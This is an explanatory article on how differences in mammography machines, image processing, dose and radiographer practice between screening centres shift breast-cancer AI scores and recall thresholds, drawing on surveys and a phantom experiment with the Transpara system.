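# How differences in mammogram acquisition between screening centres affect diagnostic AI, and whether multi-site evaluation reveals the failures

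## How a mammogram becomes an AI recall decision

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. In England, the health service screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Specialist readers look at every examination, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of the reading. An AI system analyses a woman's mammograms and gives the examination a number, called the AI score, for how suspicious it looks. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system recommends calling her back for further tests.

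The threshold stays the same while the images vary between screening centres, meaning the sites or services that take and read mammograms for a programme. Centres buy machines from different manufacturers, run different image-processing software and have different working habits, so the same breast can produce a different image, and a different score, at two centres. An AI system that did well where its developers tested it may recall far too many women elsewhere, or miss cancers that it would have caught at the original test site. Whether testing at several centres exposes such failures before they affect patients depends on what differs between the centres, starting with the X-ray tube.

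### From the X-ray tube to the image file

A mammography system consists of an X-ray machine, its detector and its acquisition software. In the X-ray tube, a high voltage drives electrons into a metal target, the anode, which emits X-rays. The tube voltage, in kilovolts (kV), sets the maximum energy of those X-rays. The tube loading, in milliampere-seconds (mAs), is the current multiplied by the exposure time, and it controls how many X-rays the tube produces. The anode metal (molybdenum, rhodium or tungsten) and a thin metal filter in front of the tube affect the mix of energies. For example, a molybdenum anode with a molybdenum filter about 30 micrometres thick produces a beam rich in X-rays of 17 to 20 kiloelectronvolts.

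These settings matter because a tumour and the normal gland around it absorb X-rays almost equally. In the mammography chapter of an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) physics handbook, Yaffe and Maidment show that the small difference between them shrinks further as X-ray energy rises. A low-energy beam gives more contrast, but the breast absorbs more of it, which raises the radiation dose. With film, a typical compromise for an average breast was a molybdenum anode and a molybdenum filter at 26 kV. With digital detectors, software can increase the contrast afterwards, so manufacturers moved to more penetrating beams, though not all to the same ones: rhodium filters at 28 or 29 kV, or tungsten anodes with silver or rhodium filters.

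Before the exposure, a plastic plate presses the breast flat. Compression spreads the tissues out so that they overlap less, holds the breast still and lowers the dose. It also reduces scatter, the X-rays that bounce inside the breast and land on the detector in the wrong place. Fico, Di Grezia and colleagues (2023), in *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part I)*, give the cost of scatter as a formula:

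C = C₀ / (1 + S/P)

Here C₀ is the contrast without scatter, and S/P is the ratio of scattered to directly transmitted X-rays. According to the IAEA chapter, that ratio ranges from about 0.3 to 1.2, depending on breast size. At 1.2, the image keeps 45% of C₀. An anti-scatter grid, a set of fine strips between the breast and the detector, cuts the ratio by a factor of about five, which would raise the contrast to 81% of C₀. The grid also blocks some of the useful X-rays, so it usually requires a higher dose, and for small breasts on a digital machine the gain in contrast may not justify that dose.

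Some detectors use a layer of caesium iodide to turn X-rays into light, then turn the light into electric charge. Others use amorphous selenium, which turns X-rays directly into charge. The size of the detector elements also varies with the design.

Breasts vary in how much radiation they absorb, so modern mammography machines use automatic exposure control to set the exposure for each one. The machine fires a very short, weak pre-exposure and measures the thickness of the breast from the position of the compression plate. From these it works out how absorbent the breast is and where the most absorbent area lies. It then selects an anode, a filter and a voltage, and sets the tube loading so that the image should reach a target quality. The manufacturer decides how to define quality and how to balance it against radiation dose.

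*Phantom-based analysis of variations in automatic exposure control across three mammography systems* (Gennaro, Del Genio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much those decisions can differ between machines. The team imaged a phantom, an object that stands in for a breast, on one GE machine and two Hologic machines, and let the automatic exposure control choose the settings. The phantom was a stack of acrylic slabs 20 to 70 mm thick, with a small aluminium square inside to create contrast. For ordinary mammograms, the GE machine used only two beams: a molybdenum target and molybdenum filter at 26 kV below 35 mm, and a rhodium target and silver filter at 34 kV from 35 mm upwards. The Hologic machines used a tungsten target and rhodium filter throughout and raised the voltage as the stack got thicker. The contrast-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly the aluminium square stands out from the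 random graininess around it, averaged 19.4 on the GE machine and 7.4 on the Hologic machines, although the average dose on the Hologic machines was only 9.5% below that of GE's standard mode.

That gap does not mean one machine is worse at showing cancers. A metal square in uniform plastic is very different from a tumour in a breast, and the Hologic detectors have smaller elements (70 micrometres against 100), each of which collects fewer X-rays. For an AI system, the consistency of the difference probably matters more than its direction. Repeated exposures on the same machine varied by less than 5%, so each design affects its images in a stable way. Images from the same model can also differ between centres, because the GE machine offers three exposure modes. Compared with the standard mode, one raised the dose by 32.5% on average and another cut it by 24%.

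Correcting the detector's output for flaws in the detector gives a nearly raw *for-processing image*. The manufacturer's software then sharpens it, adjusts its contrast and makes other changes to produce the *for-presentation image*, which human readers and most AI systems use. Both kinds are sent as files in DICOM, the common format for medical images. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022), part of the standard that the US electrical manufacturers' association publishes, defines the two kinds by their purpose and deliberately leaves the processing between them unspecified, on the grounds that detectors and algorithms are too diverse to standardise. Manufacturers are expected to put the details in private entries in the file's header, which are useful to those who already know the algorithm. The edition current in 2026, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026), keeps the same division.

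The header must also record the view and the side of the body, and it can include the distance from the X-ray source to the detector and the dose to the glandular tissue, according to NEMA's specifications for mammography. Gennaro and colleagues read the anode, filter, voltage and exposure of every image from the header. A centre can therefore check its beam settings afterwards much more easily than it can find out how a software update changed the sharpness of its for-presentation images.

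### Readers, recall and interval cancers

A screening examination normally has four images. England's *Breast screening pathway requirements* call for two mammograms of each breast every three years for women from 50 up to their 71st birthday. The usual views are the craniocaudal, taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique, taken at an angle from the side, which shows more of the tissue near the chest muscle. The programme also requires double reading, so two people judge every examination. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman, the case goes to arbitration (Public Health England, *Arbitration guidance*), typically by a third reader or a small group.

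Recall means an invitation to an assessment clinic for a physical examination, more imaging and, if necessary, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. The recall rate is the share of screened women whom a centre recalls, or whom an AI system would recall. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. Neither rate means much alone, since a centre could find more cancers by recalling nearly everyone. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, which applies to the English programme, therefore tells services to consider both rates together with the positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer. It warns that high recall rates cause needless anxiety and create avoidable work for assessment clinics.

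Missed cancers come to light much later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* reports that for every 1,000 women screened in England, screening finds 8 cancers and about 3 more appear in the following three years. On review, about 80% of interval cancers showed no sign on the earlier mammogram, while 20% were visible, though usually only with hindsight.

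Sensitivity, the share of cancers that a test catches, depends on which interval cancers count as misses. If all of them count, the English programme catches 8 of 11, or 73%. If only the visible ones count, it catches 8 of 8.6, or 93%. Two accuracy studies can therefore differ by twenty points because of this choice alone, even with the same readers and images.

### Score, threshold and AUC

An AI system might, for example, act as one of the two readers or sort examinations so that people look at the suspicious ones first. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) point out that these jobs call for different thresholds in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, a study from the AI developer Kheiron and Imperial College London. A sorting tool needs almost perfect sensitivity and can tolerate many false alarms. A second reader should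 perform roughly as well as a human reader, which also requires decent specificity, the share of healthy women whom the test correctly clears.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Threshold calibration means choosing a point on this trade-off using a set of examinations with known outcomes. The chosen trade-off holds for new patients only if their scores are distributed like those in the calibration set.

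Researchers often prefer to measure performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it allows a fair comparison of AI systems with different scales but is a poor way to check whether a particular threshold still works.

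### Acquisition shift and its neighbours

When an AI system performs differently at a new centre, the machines are only one suspect. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, provide a way of keeping the suspects apart. Write Z for the woman's real anatomy, including any tumour, X for the image and Y for the label that the AI system should predict. Nobody observes Z directly; the image is an imperfect measurement of it. Let D stand for the setting, say the development data or a new centre. If the label is a cancer confirmed by biopsy, then the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy shapes the image, which gives

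P_D(X, Y, Z) = P_D(Y) · P_D(Z | Y) · P_D(X | Z)

Acquisition shift is a change in the last factor, P(X | Z), which describes how the image depends on the anatomy. The women and their tumours are the same, but a different scanner, protocol or processing method produces different images of them. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common the disease is. The middle factor can also change, if the disease takes a different physical form in the new setting. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift.

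Some labels come from the image itself, for example when the AI system learns to predict what a radiologist would write down. The chain then runs from anatomy to image to label:

P_D(X, Y, Z) = P_D(Z) · P_D(X | Z) · P_D(Y | X)

Population shift is a change in P(Z), for example when the women screened are older or of different ancestry. Annotation shift is a change in P(Y | X), where two centres would label the same image differently because their grading rules or their readers' experience differ. Acquisition shift is a change in the same factor in both chains.

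These kinds of shift need different remedies. Relabelling cases, for example, will not help with a new detector. Prevalence shift is almost universal in this field because developers tend to train and test on collections with a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns AI for early oesophageal cancer, identifies three steps where prevalence shift needs attention: recalibrating the model, turning scores into decisions, and measuring performance.

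In real data, these shifts tend to occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on sharp scans of mostly younger men and then used on ordinary scans of older men. Both the image quality and the patients change, and the model may have learned that image quality predicts cancer. The same problem could arise in mammography if a hospital took most of its cancer cases on one machine and most of its healthy cases on another, because a network could then score well by recognising the machine.

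Researchers can study the shifts separately by producing them deliberately. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) did this with a mammography collection from six scanners, changing the mix of labels in the test set to simulate prevalence shift and the mix of scanners to simulate acquisition shift. The simulated acquisition shift may also include differences between the women imaged on each scanner. Holding Z strictly constant requires imaging the same object on two machines or processing the same exposure twice.

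### What a shift of half a point does

A made-up example shows how much damage a modest acquisition shift can do. Suppose that AI scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for healthy women and 2.5 for women with cancer. With a threshold of 1.645, the system recalls 5% of healthy women and catches about 80% of cancers. Now a centre installs a machine whose images make the system add 0.5 to every score. The system then recalls any woman whose old score would have been at least 1.145, so the new machine has the same effect as an unannounced 0.5 cut in the threshold. A machine whose images lower every score by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the threshold to 2.145.

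To turn the percentages into people, take 10,000 women of whom 90 have cancer, close to the English detection rate.

| Change in every score | Healthy women recalled | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled, of 9,910 | Cancers missed, of 90 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 80% | 496 | 18 | 0.96 |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 91% | 1,250 | 8 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 64% | 158 | 33 | 0.96 |

The upward shift increases the number of cancers found by ten and the number of healthy women called back by about 750. The downward shift cuts the assessment clinic's workload by more than half but nearly doubles the number of missed cancers.

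The AUC does not change. It is the chance that a random cancer score exceeds a random healthy score, and anything the machine adds to both scores cancels out of the difference between them. That difference has mean 2.5 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.96, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Real shifts are unlikely to be this uniform, and they may well be larger for some breasts than for others. But any distortion that keeps all the scores in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, even if it alters the spacing between them.

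Prevalence shift changes the proportion of recalled women who have cancer but leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC as they are in the first row. Among the 10,000 screened women, 13% of those the AI system recalls have cancer. If half of the women in a test set had cancer, the figure would be 94%.

### Threshold failure and loss of discrimination

In the example, the AI system still ranks women as well as before, and only the cut-off is wrong. This is called a threshold failure. Roschewitz and colleagues found this pattern when they set a threshold on images from Hologic machines and applied it to images from three other manufacturers. The AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. Simulating a software update that sharpened the images caused a similar change, which was sudden. In principle, moving the threshold or realigning the scores can correct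 the problem.

A loss of discrimination is more serious, because the ranking itself gets worse. Suppose that a new machine blurs the fine detail that reveals many cancers, so that the mean score of cancer cases falls from 2.5 to 1.5 while healthy women's scores stay the same. The AUC drops to 0.86, and at the old threshold the AI system catches only 44% of cancers. Lowering the threshold until it caught 80% again would make it recall 26% of healthy women instead of 5%. No threshold restores the original performance, because the two groups' scores now overlap more.

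The two failures also differ in how soon anyone would notice. With the half-point shifts, the share of all women the AI system recalls goes from 5.7% to 13.3% or 2.2%, which a centre can see within weeks, before any diagnosis is in. With the blurred cancers, it goes from 5.7% to 5.4%, which could easily be mistaken for chance. The evidence would be that the system caught 40 cancers instead of 72. Those it missed would be left to the human readers or, if they missed them too, would turn up as interval cancers over the next three years.

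## What differs between centres: a survey of 497 UK machines

Whether two centres would produce different images of the same breast depends a great deal on how they set up their machines. Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025) compared these settings across the UK in *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*. They wrote to 35 medical physics departments that test mammography machines, and 28 sent data on 497 machines of seven models.

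Most of the departments already had suitable images because, for routine quality control, they X-ray a test object, or phantom, called TORMAM and process the image as they would a patient's. Half of the phantom imitates breast tissue and contains clusters of calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The other half contains geometric shapes that mimic features of tumours. The team wrote a program to read 93 selected entries from the header of each processed ("for-presentation") image. They kept only the latest image from each machine, which gave images from January 2023 to February 2024.

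Every department imaged a copy of the same test object, TORMAM, so differences between the images come mainly from the machines rather than from differences between women's breasts. But TORMAM is not very breast-like, and its copies differ inside. Processing software adapts to each image, so it may treat the object differently from a real breast. Some header entries were blank, and others may be wrong. The sample also mixes screening units with clinics that assess recalled women or see women with symptoms. These clinics may need different settings, so a screening programme alone could be more uniform than the totals suggest. The survey shows how much the images vary, but not how much AI scores would vary, because the team ran no AI system on them.

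### Software and image processing

| Model | Machines | Software versions | Processing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 128 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 151 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 33 | 2 | 6 |

The seven Fujifilm machines had seven software versions and five processing set-ups between them, with large differences in contrast. For the bigger groups, the counts don't show how many machines used each setting. As many as 34 of the 43 Siemens Inspirations could share one of the ten settings, which would make that model much more uniform than the number of settings suggests.

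Some updates affect only other parts of the machine, so a new version number does not always mean that the images have changed. But Mackenzie and colleagues know of past updates that changed the calibration of the automatic exposure control, the contrast, the look of the skin edge and the display of implants. Others changed how the software handles metal objects, or the flat-fielding, which evens out differences in brightness across the detector.

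The processing settings act on the image more directly. Contrast settings control how far apart the greys of fat, gland and tumour are. On the Siemens Inspiration, they include Med, MedHigh and High. More contrast makes a faint mass stand out, but it can also turn the lightest areas solid white and the darkest solid black, which hides any detail there.

Other settings affect sharpness. GE machines can correct for blur from the imaging process at three strengths, and the survey found all three in use on both GE models. A stronger correction makes the edge of a calcification crisper but tends to make random noise more visible.

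The compressed breast gets thinner towards the skin, so more X-rays pass through and the tissue there would look too dark without correction. The software brightens it to match the rest. The method it uses affects how well a reader can see tissue near the skin and where the breast appears to end, which could matter to an AI system that starts by finding the outline of the breast.

Hologic machines made up 56% of the survey. They record their settings in a single header entry with up to 145 parts. Most of the values were the same from machine to machine, but some differed. Centres can choose several of the settings, including the contrast and the look of the skin line.

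One centre appeared to use its own version of Siemens processing. The setting had the centre's name, and its parameters were unlike those of any other machine in the survey. An AI developer could train on a huge collection of Siemens images that included none processed this way.

The team also compared a few images by eye. One machine's images of TORMAM, taken five months apart, were visibly different after a change in its processing factors. Images from two centres with the same model but different settings were also visibly different. The machine that changed is probably the harder case for anyone testing an AI system, because a test at that centre in the first month would have been a poor guide to the system's performance there in the sixth.

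### Dose, grids, paddles and detectors

A service engineer can set the automatic exposure control on a Siemens machine to use a higher or lower dose than the standard, which counts as 100%. Of the 76 Siemens machines in the survey, 25 used the standard dose, 46 a higher one and five a lower one. Six of the Inspiration machines were set to 150%. All five low-dose machines used a mode called PRIME, which works without an anti-scatter grid and so needs less radiation.

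Dose mainly affects noise. X-rays reach the detector at random, which makes the image grainy. The graininess relative to the signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so raising the dose from 100% to 150% divides it by √1.5, a reduction of about 18%. The percentages are not fully comparable between machines, because the standard dose is whatever achieves a certain image quality. A dose of 120% on one system could mean less radiation than 100% on another.

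Most of the GE machines in the survey used the standard dose level, a few used the higher one and none used the lower one. A physicist can change the level by hand for a single exposure, so some recorded doses may differ from those patients receive.

Anti-scatter grids differed even between machines from the same manufacturer. Hologic originally fitted a cellular grid but later switched to a more conventional one with parallel strips. All the 3Dimensions machines had the newer design, while 78% of the Selenia Dimensions machines had the older one. A centre that replaces an old Hologic machine with a new one may therefore change its grid, and with it the amount of scatter in its images, without changing manufacturer.

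Compression paddles can be flat, curved or flexible, and each shape makes the breast thicker in some places than in others. The software is designed to correct for this, but the correction may change how the image looks. The survey found many kinds of paddle, but the paddle a physicist uses for a test object may not be the one radiographers use for women.

Detector material and element size vary by manufacturer. Hologic, Siemens and Fujifilm use amorphous selenium, with elements about 70, 85 and 50 micrometres wide respectively. GE uses caesium iodide, with elements 100 micrometres wide. A calcification half a millimetre wide therefore spans about ten elements on a Fujifilm machine, seven on a Hologic, six on a Siemens and five on a GE. Wider elements give less noise but less fine detail. Software can rescale images to the same pixel size before an AI system reads them, but it cannot restore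 detail that the detector did not capture.

An AI developer can look up which detector each machine model uses and make sure the test set includes images from it. Processing and dose settings are harder to cover because a service visit can change them.

### Compression, positioning and repeat images

Two centres with identical machines and settings can produce different images, because radiographers differ in how they position and compress the breast. Norway's screening programme recommends a compression force of 108 to 177 newtons. Waade, Moshina and colleagues checked 17,951 examinations from 14 centres in early 2014 and found that only 59% of the mammograms were within that range (*Compression forces used in the Norwegian Breast Cancer Screening Program*). The share was 16.5% at one centre and 95.5% at another.

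The mean force ranged from 91 newtons at one centre to 147 at another. Norwegian rules allow a machine's displayed force to be off by up to 10 newtons either way, so display errors in compliant machines could explain at most 20 newtons of that 56-newton gap. Local habit seems to matter more. When each factor was considered separately, the radiographer accounted for 36% of the variation in force, the centre for 26%, the manufacturer for 7% and the woman's body mass index for 4%. These figures overlap, since each radiographer mostly works at one centre.

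Compression force is only a rough guide to how thin the breast becomes. Hudson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *To what extent are objectively measured mammographic imaging techniques associated with compression*, studied 80,495 screening examinations in south-west London, where the compressed breast was 56 mm thick on average. After adjustment for age, breast size and density, each extra 10 newtons was associated with a breast about 1 mm thinner. At that rate, the gap in force between the Norwegian centres would correspond to a 5 or 6 mm difference in thickness. The difference could well be less, because above a certain pressure the breast hardly gets any thinner. Each extra degree of tilt in a flexible paddle was associated with a breast about 1.5 mm thicker and a dose about 2.5% higher.

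The mean compression force in London was 83 newtons, lower than at any of the 14 Norwegian centres. An AI system moved from one programme to the other could therefore receive images of differently compressed breasts even if the machines were the same. The automatic exposure control may also respond to a thicker breast with a more penetrating beam. A Swedish team has used a phantom to test how such a beam affects AI scores.

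Positioning determines which tissue appears in the image. In the oblique view, radiographers try to include a good wedge of chest muscle, a sign that the image reaches the tissue at the back of the breast. Karić, Šegota Ritoša and Valković Zujić (2026), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Pectoral Muscle Visualisation as an Indicator of Positioning Quality*, measured this muscle in 464 screening images taken by nine radiographers at one Croatian hospital in early 2020. All nine had completed the same positioning course and followed the same protocol, yet mean muscle width ranged from 35 to 54 mm across radiographers, and mean compression force ranged from 117 to 185 newtons.

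Each radiographer contributed only about 50 images, and women's anatomy also affects how much muscle shows, so the exact ranking of the nine is not very reliable. But the differences in muscle width were much larger than would be expected by chance. For an AI system, a wide band of muscle means more bright tissue that is not breast, while a narrow band may mean that a cancer near the chest wall is missing from the image, so the system cannot detect it at any threshold.

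In 2023/24, at most 0.1% of women at each of Northern Ireland's four screening units had to return for new images because the originals were too poor (a technical recall), according to the Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026). Technical repeats, where the radiographer takes an image again during the same visit, were more common, at 1.1% in one unit and 2.2% in another. Under the national standard, a rate below 2% is acceptable and a rate below 1.2% is achievable. England based its thresholds on the interquartile range of services' results in 2018–19, as *breast screening supporting information* explains, so they reflect existing variation between services.

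Holen, Hofvind and colleagues (2026) report in *Kvalitetsstatus i Mammografiprogrammet* that technical recalls in Norway were also 0.1% or lower in 2024–25. Since January 2024, Norwegian centres have been expected to submit image quality grades twice a year, rating each image perfect, adequate or inadequate. Such grades are hard to compare between centres because even experienced assessors disagree with each other and with their own earlier grades, as *Comparison of two automated PGMI-based software tools for breast positioning quality assessment* describes for a similar four-level scale. Most of the variation in the images an AI system receives is probably among those that radiographers found good enough to keep.

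### Skin markers, implants and devices

Some centres stick small metal markers on the skin before taking a mammogram. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz, 2024) describes a US practice in which a circle marks a mole and a triangle marks a palpable lump. These markers show up bright white, as do pacemakers and breast implants.

The team hand-labelled 22,012 images from a large US collection and trained a detector to find such objects in the rest. The detector found at least one in 22% of the 398,458 images, though this figure includes the plates that radiographers use to magnify or press on one small area. The team then trained an AI classifier to separate normal images from those with any finding, including benign ones.

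The classifier's AUC was 0.86 with or without mole markers. It fell to 0.83 for images with pacemakers and other devices, 0.79 for images with triangles and 0.72 for images with implants. When the team applied one threshold to all the images, the classifier labelled nearly every image with a triangle abnormal, and its specificity also dropped substantially for implants and devices. Triangles, implants and devices therefore both shifted the scores and made the ranking worse.

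Across the collection, 66% of the images with a triangle had a finding, compared with 24% of all images. A classifier that treated the triangle as a warning sign would be right about two-thirds of the time on those images, without using any information from the breast itself. At a centre that used triangles to mark something harmless, such as old scars, the same classifier would cause healthy women to be called back. The risk is probably smaller in organised screening than in a US collection that also includes women with lumps. Implants are a more general concern, because women with implants attend screening too.

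### How processing affects human readers

The evidence suggests that image processing affects radiologists' performance mainly for calcifications. In *Effect of image processing version on detection of non-calcification cancers*, Warren, Cooke and colleagues (2013) processed images of 190 patients in three ways with Hologic software: full enhancement, low contrast, and a film-like version with no enhancement. Eighty of the cases had cancers without calcifications, and seven experienced readers detected these cancers about equally well in all three versions.

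In 2014 the group published a larger study that also included 80 pairs of images with simulated calcification clusters, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Standard mammography image processing best for calcifications*. The team measured accuracy as roughly the chance that a reader rates a real lesion as more suspicious than the worst false alarm on a healthy image. This time processing did affect the results for calcifications. Accuracy was 0.65 with full enhancement, 0.63 with low contrast and 0.61 with none, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *consider image processing type mammography when detecting cancers*. For the other cancers there was again no significant difference. Removing all enhancement is a drastic change, so a loss of 0.04 suggests that readers cope fairly well.

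Boita, van Engen and colleagues (2021), in *How does image quality affect radiologists’ perceived ability for image interpretation*, showed 15 radiologists from five countries a set of mammograms, each in its original form and in six increasingly degraded versions. The radiologists picked the most degraded version they would still accept. They typically accepted noise equivalent to a 30% cut in dose when the image contained calcifications and a 45% cut when it did not. For contrast, they rarely accepted more than the first step in either direction.

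The radiologists in that study already knew where the lesions were, so it measured what they were comfortable with, not what they would have found. Comparing it with Warren's results suggests that readers may object to a change in contrast that hardly affects how many masses they find. Conversely, Mackenzie and colleagues point to a software upgrade in Aberdeen that affected an AI system although the images looked much the same to readers. A centre therefore cannot rely on its radiologists to notice every change that affects the AI system.

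## Beam settings and AI scores: a phantom experiment in Sweden

In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) X-rayed a phantom 360 times to measure how much dose and beam settings change an AI score. They used a phantom because this measurement takes hundreds of exposures of one breast, which no woman could safely undergo.

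The phantom imitated a breast compressed to 36 mm, with realistic fat and glandular tissue. It contained a spiculated mass (one with spikes radiating from its edge) about 16 mm across. Breast radiologists at the hospital found the mass highly suspicious and would have recalled a woman who had it.

The AI system was Transpara 2.1.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100, then converts the highest region score in the examination into an overall score from 1 to 10. The team used only the region score for the mass and recorded a zero if Transpara did not mark the mass.

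Under automatic exposure control, the Siemens Inspiration machine selected a tungsten anode, a rhodium filter, 27 kV and 71 mAs. The team then set the exposure by hand, combining four voltages (23 to 35 kV), six tube loadings (10 to 280 mAs) and three anode and filter pairs. They exposed the phantom five times at each combination and kept the hospital's usual processing settings.

### Contrast and noise

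Cutting the tube loading from 71 to 10 mAs leaves a seventh of the X-rays and makes the noise about 2.7 times as large relative to the signal.

Raising the voltage reduces contrast somewhat, but it also makes the tube produce more X-rays, and more of them get through the breast, so the noise falls. A higher voltage should therefore help most when the image is very noisy.

The filter's metal absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a certain energy, about 20 kiloelectronvolts for molybdenum and 23 for rhodium. This narrows the beam to a band of energies and improves contrast, according to *Calibration coefficients of dosimeters used in mammography for various target/filter combinations*. The choice of anode and filter also changes the dose. At 27 kV and 71 mAs, the recorded dose was 0.93 milligray with a tungsten anode and rhodium filter, 2.0 with molybdenum for both, and 1.9 with a molybdenum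 anode and rhodium filter. Comparing anode and filter pairs at equal settings therefore mixes the effect of beam energy with that of dose.

### Low scores at low dose, then a plateau

Transpara marked the mass in every image taken with automatic exposure. *Assessing the robustness of AI-generated lesion risk scores* (Alström, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports that Transpara marked the mass in 92% to 94% of images taken with manual settings, depending on the anode and filter.

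With tungsten and rhodium, the mean score was low only at 23 kV with 10 or 20 mAs, and at 27 kV with 10 mAs. Those images were very noisy, and the masses that the AI system missed scored zero, which lowered the mean. Above those doses, increasing the dose did not reliably raise the score. A pilot by Tingberg, Dahlblom and colleagues, *AI lesion risk score at different exposure settings* (2024), had already found that the AI system missed the lesion at low dose. In the larger experiment, the problem occurred at doses well below those that clinics use.

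The team fitted straight lines to the scores. The table gives the change in score for each extra kilovolt, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05.

| Tube loading | Tungsten/rhodium | Molybdenum/molybdenum | Molybdenum/rhodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mAs | +2.5* | +2.8* | +3.0* |
| 20 mAs | +2.4* | +3.3* | +1.9* |
| 36 mAs | +0.5 | +1.4* | +0.4 |
| 71 mAs | −0.2 | +2.2* | −0.1 |
| 140 mAs | 0.0 | +1.5* | −0.9* |
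| 280 mAs | +0.7* | −0.3 | −2.9* |

The top two rows fit the physics, since in a noisy image the extra X-rays from a higher voltage outweigh the lost contrast. At 10 mAs, going from 23 to 35 kV raised the score by at least 30 points. At 71 mAs, voltage made no clear difference with a rhodium filter, but it still did when the anode and filter were both molybdenum.

The bottom row is harder to explain. Lost contrast could account for the steep fall with molybdenum and rhodium, but then the score should not have risen with tungsten and rhodium. Alström and colleagues suggest that images at such high doses and voltages, which few centres would ever produce, may be unlike those Transpara was trained on.

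The paper contains 30 of these regressions, counting those for tube loading, and 21 had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two. The team did not adjust for the number of tests because they were looking for relationships to explore further. A strict adjustment, dividing 0.05 by 30, would leave about 14 significant. Exposure clearly affects the score somewhere in this range, but the results with higher p-values, such as the one for tungsten and rhodium at 31 kV (p = 0.041), are weak evidence. A straight line also poorly describes scores that rise and then level off.

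### Identical exposures, different scores

The most surprising result was that scores varied widely between repeated exposures at the same settings. At the usual clinical setting, five exposures of the same phantom scored between 33 and 56, with a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 9. At 36 mAs, the scores ranged from 36 to 63. According to the team, the spread near the clinical settings covers more than one of the risk categories that Transpara shows to clinicians.

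*EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for evaluating measurements from medical images, gives standard formulas for this kind of variation. Suppose that someone measures each subject twice and takes the difference, d. The mean difference d̄ is the systematic offset between the two measurements. The standard deviation of the differences, s_d, describes the random part, and it is √2 times the standard deviation of repeated measurements on one subject, s_w. About 95% of differences should fall within

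d̄ ± 1.96 s_d

For two exposures on the same machine, the mean difference in scores (d̄) should be about zero. If the within-breast standard deviation (s_w) is 9, the standard deviation of the differences (s_d) is 12.7, and two scores for the same breast could easily differ by up to 25 points.

If the threshold were a region score of 50, a mass with a mean score of 42 and a standard deviation of 9 would reach it in about 19% of exposures. If another machine lowered every score by 10 points, the same mass would reach it in only 2%. Random variation makes the result for a borderline cancer partly a matter of chance at every centre, and a systematic shift like this would also make the cancer less likely to be flagged for all such women at one centre.

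Averaging scores over thousands of women largely cancels out random errors but does not reduce a systematic shift. Any ordinary evaluation already includes the random errors, because each woman's image is just one of many that the machine might have produced. These errors lower the AUC, and threshold calibration takes them into account.

Random variation can still create a difference between centres if one centre has more of it. In the earlier made-up example, healthy women's scores had a standard deviation of 1, and the AI system recalled 5% of these women. If noisier images raised the standard deviation to 1.1, the system would recall 6.7%, even if the average score stayed the same.

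### What could cause the spread

X-ray noise is the obvious possible cause, since its pattern changes with every exposure. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness* (2023), a study of computed tomography (CT), shows that noise alone can change a neural network's answer. The network had to name the part of the body in each scan of a phantom. At 25 mAs it misclassified 86 of 150 chest scans, while at 200 mAs simulated noise changed the answer for only about 1%. Mammography networks can be sensitive too. In *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening*, Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues (2020) altered mammograms in four ways known to disrupt classifiers of everyday photographs, and all four also affected a screening classifier.

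But if noise were the only cause, the spread should shrink as the dose rises. With tungsten and rhodium, it was widest at 36 mAs, at least among the settings where Transpara found the mass all five times. Perhaps a score in the middle of the scale shifts more easily than one near the top. The thesis provides some support for this, because when Alström also imaged the phantom with tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional picture, the scores were steadier and about 25 points higher. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*, a woman's spiculated mass also scored higher on tomosynthesis, at 95 compared with 82 on an ordinary mammogram, and only the higher score would have led to recall.

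Moving the phantom does not seem to explain the spread in scores. The thesis includes sets of automatic exposures, mostly 20 per set, in which Alström moved the phantom or released the compression plate, and the mean scores on ordinary mammograms did not differ significantly. Running one image file through Transpara several times would show whether the software adds to the spread, but the paper reports no such test.

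### One phantom, one mass, one machine

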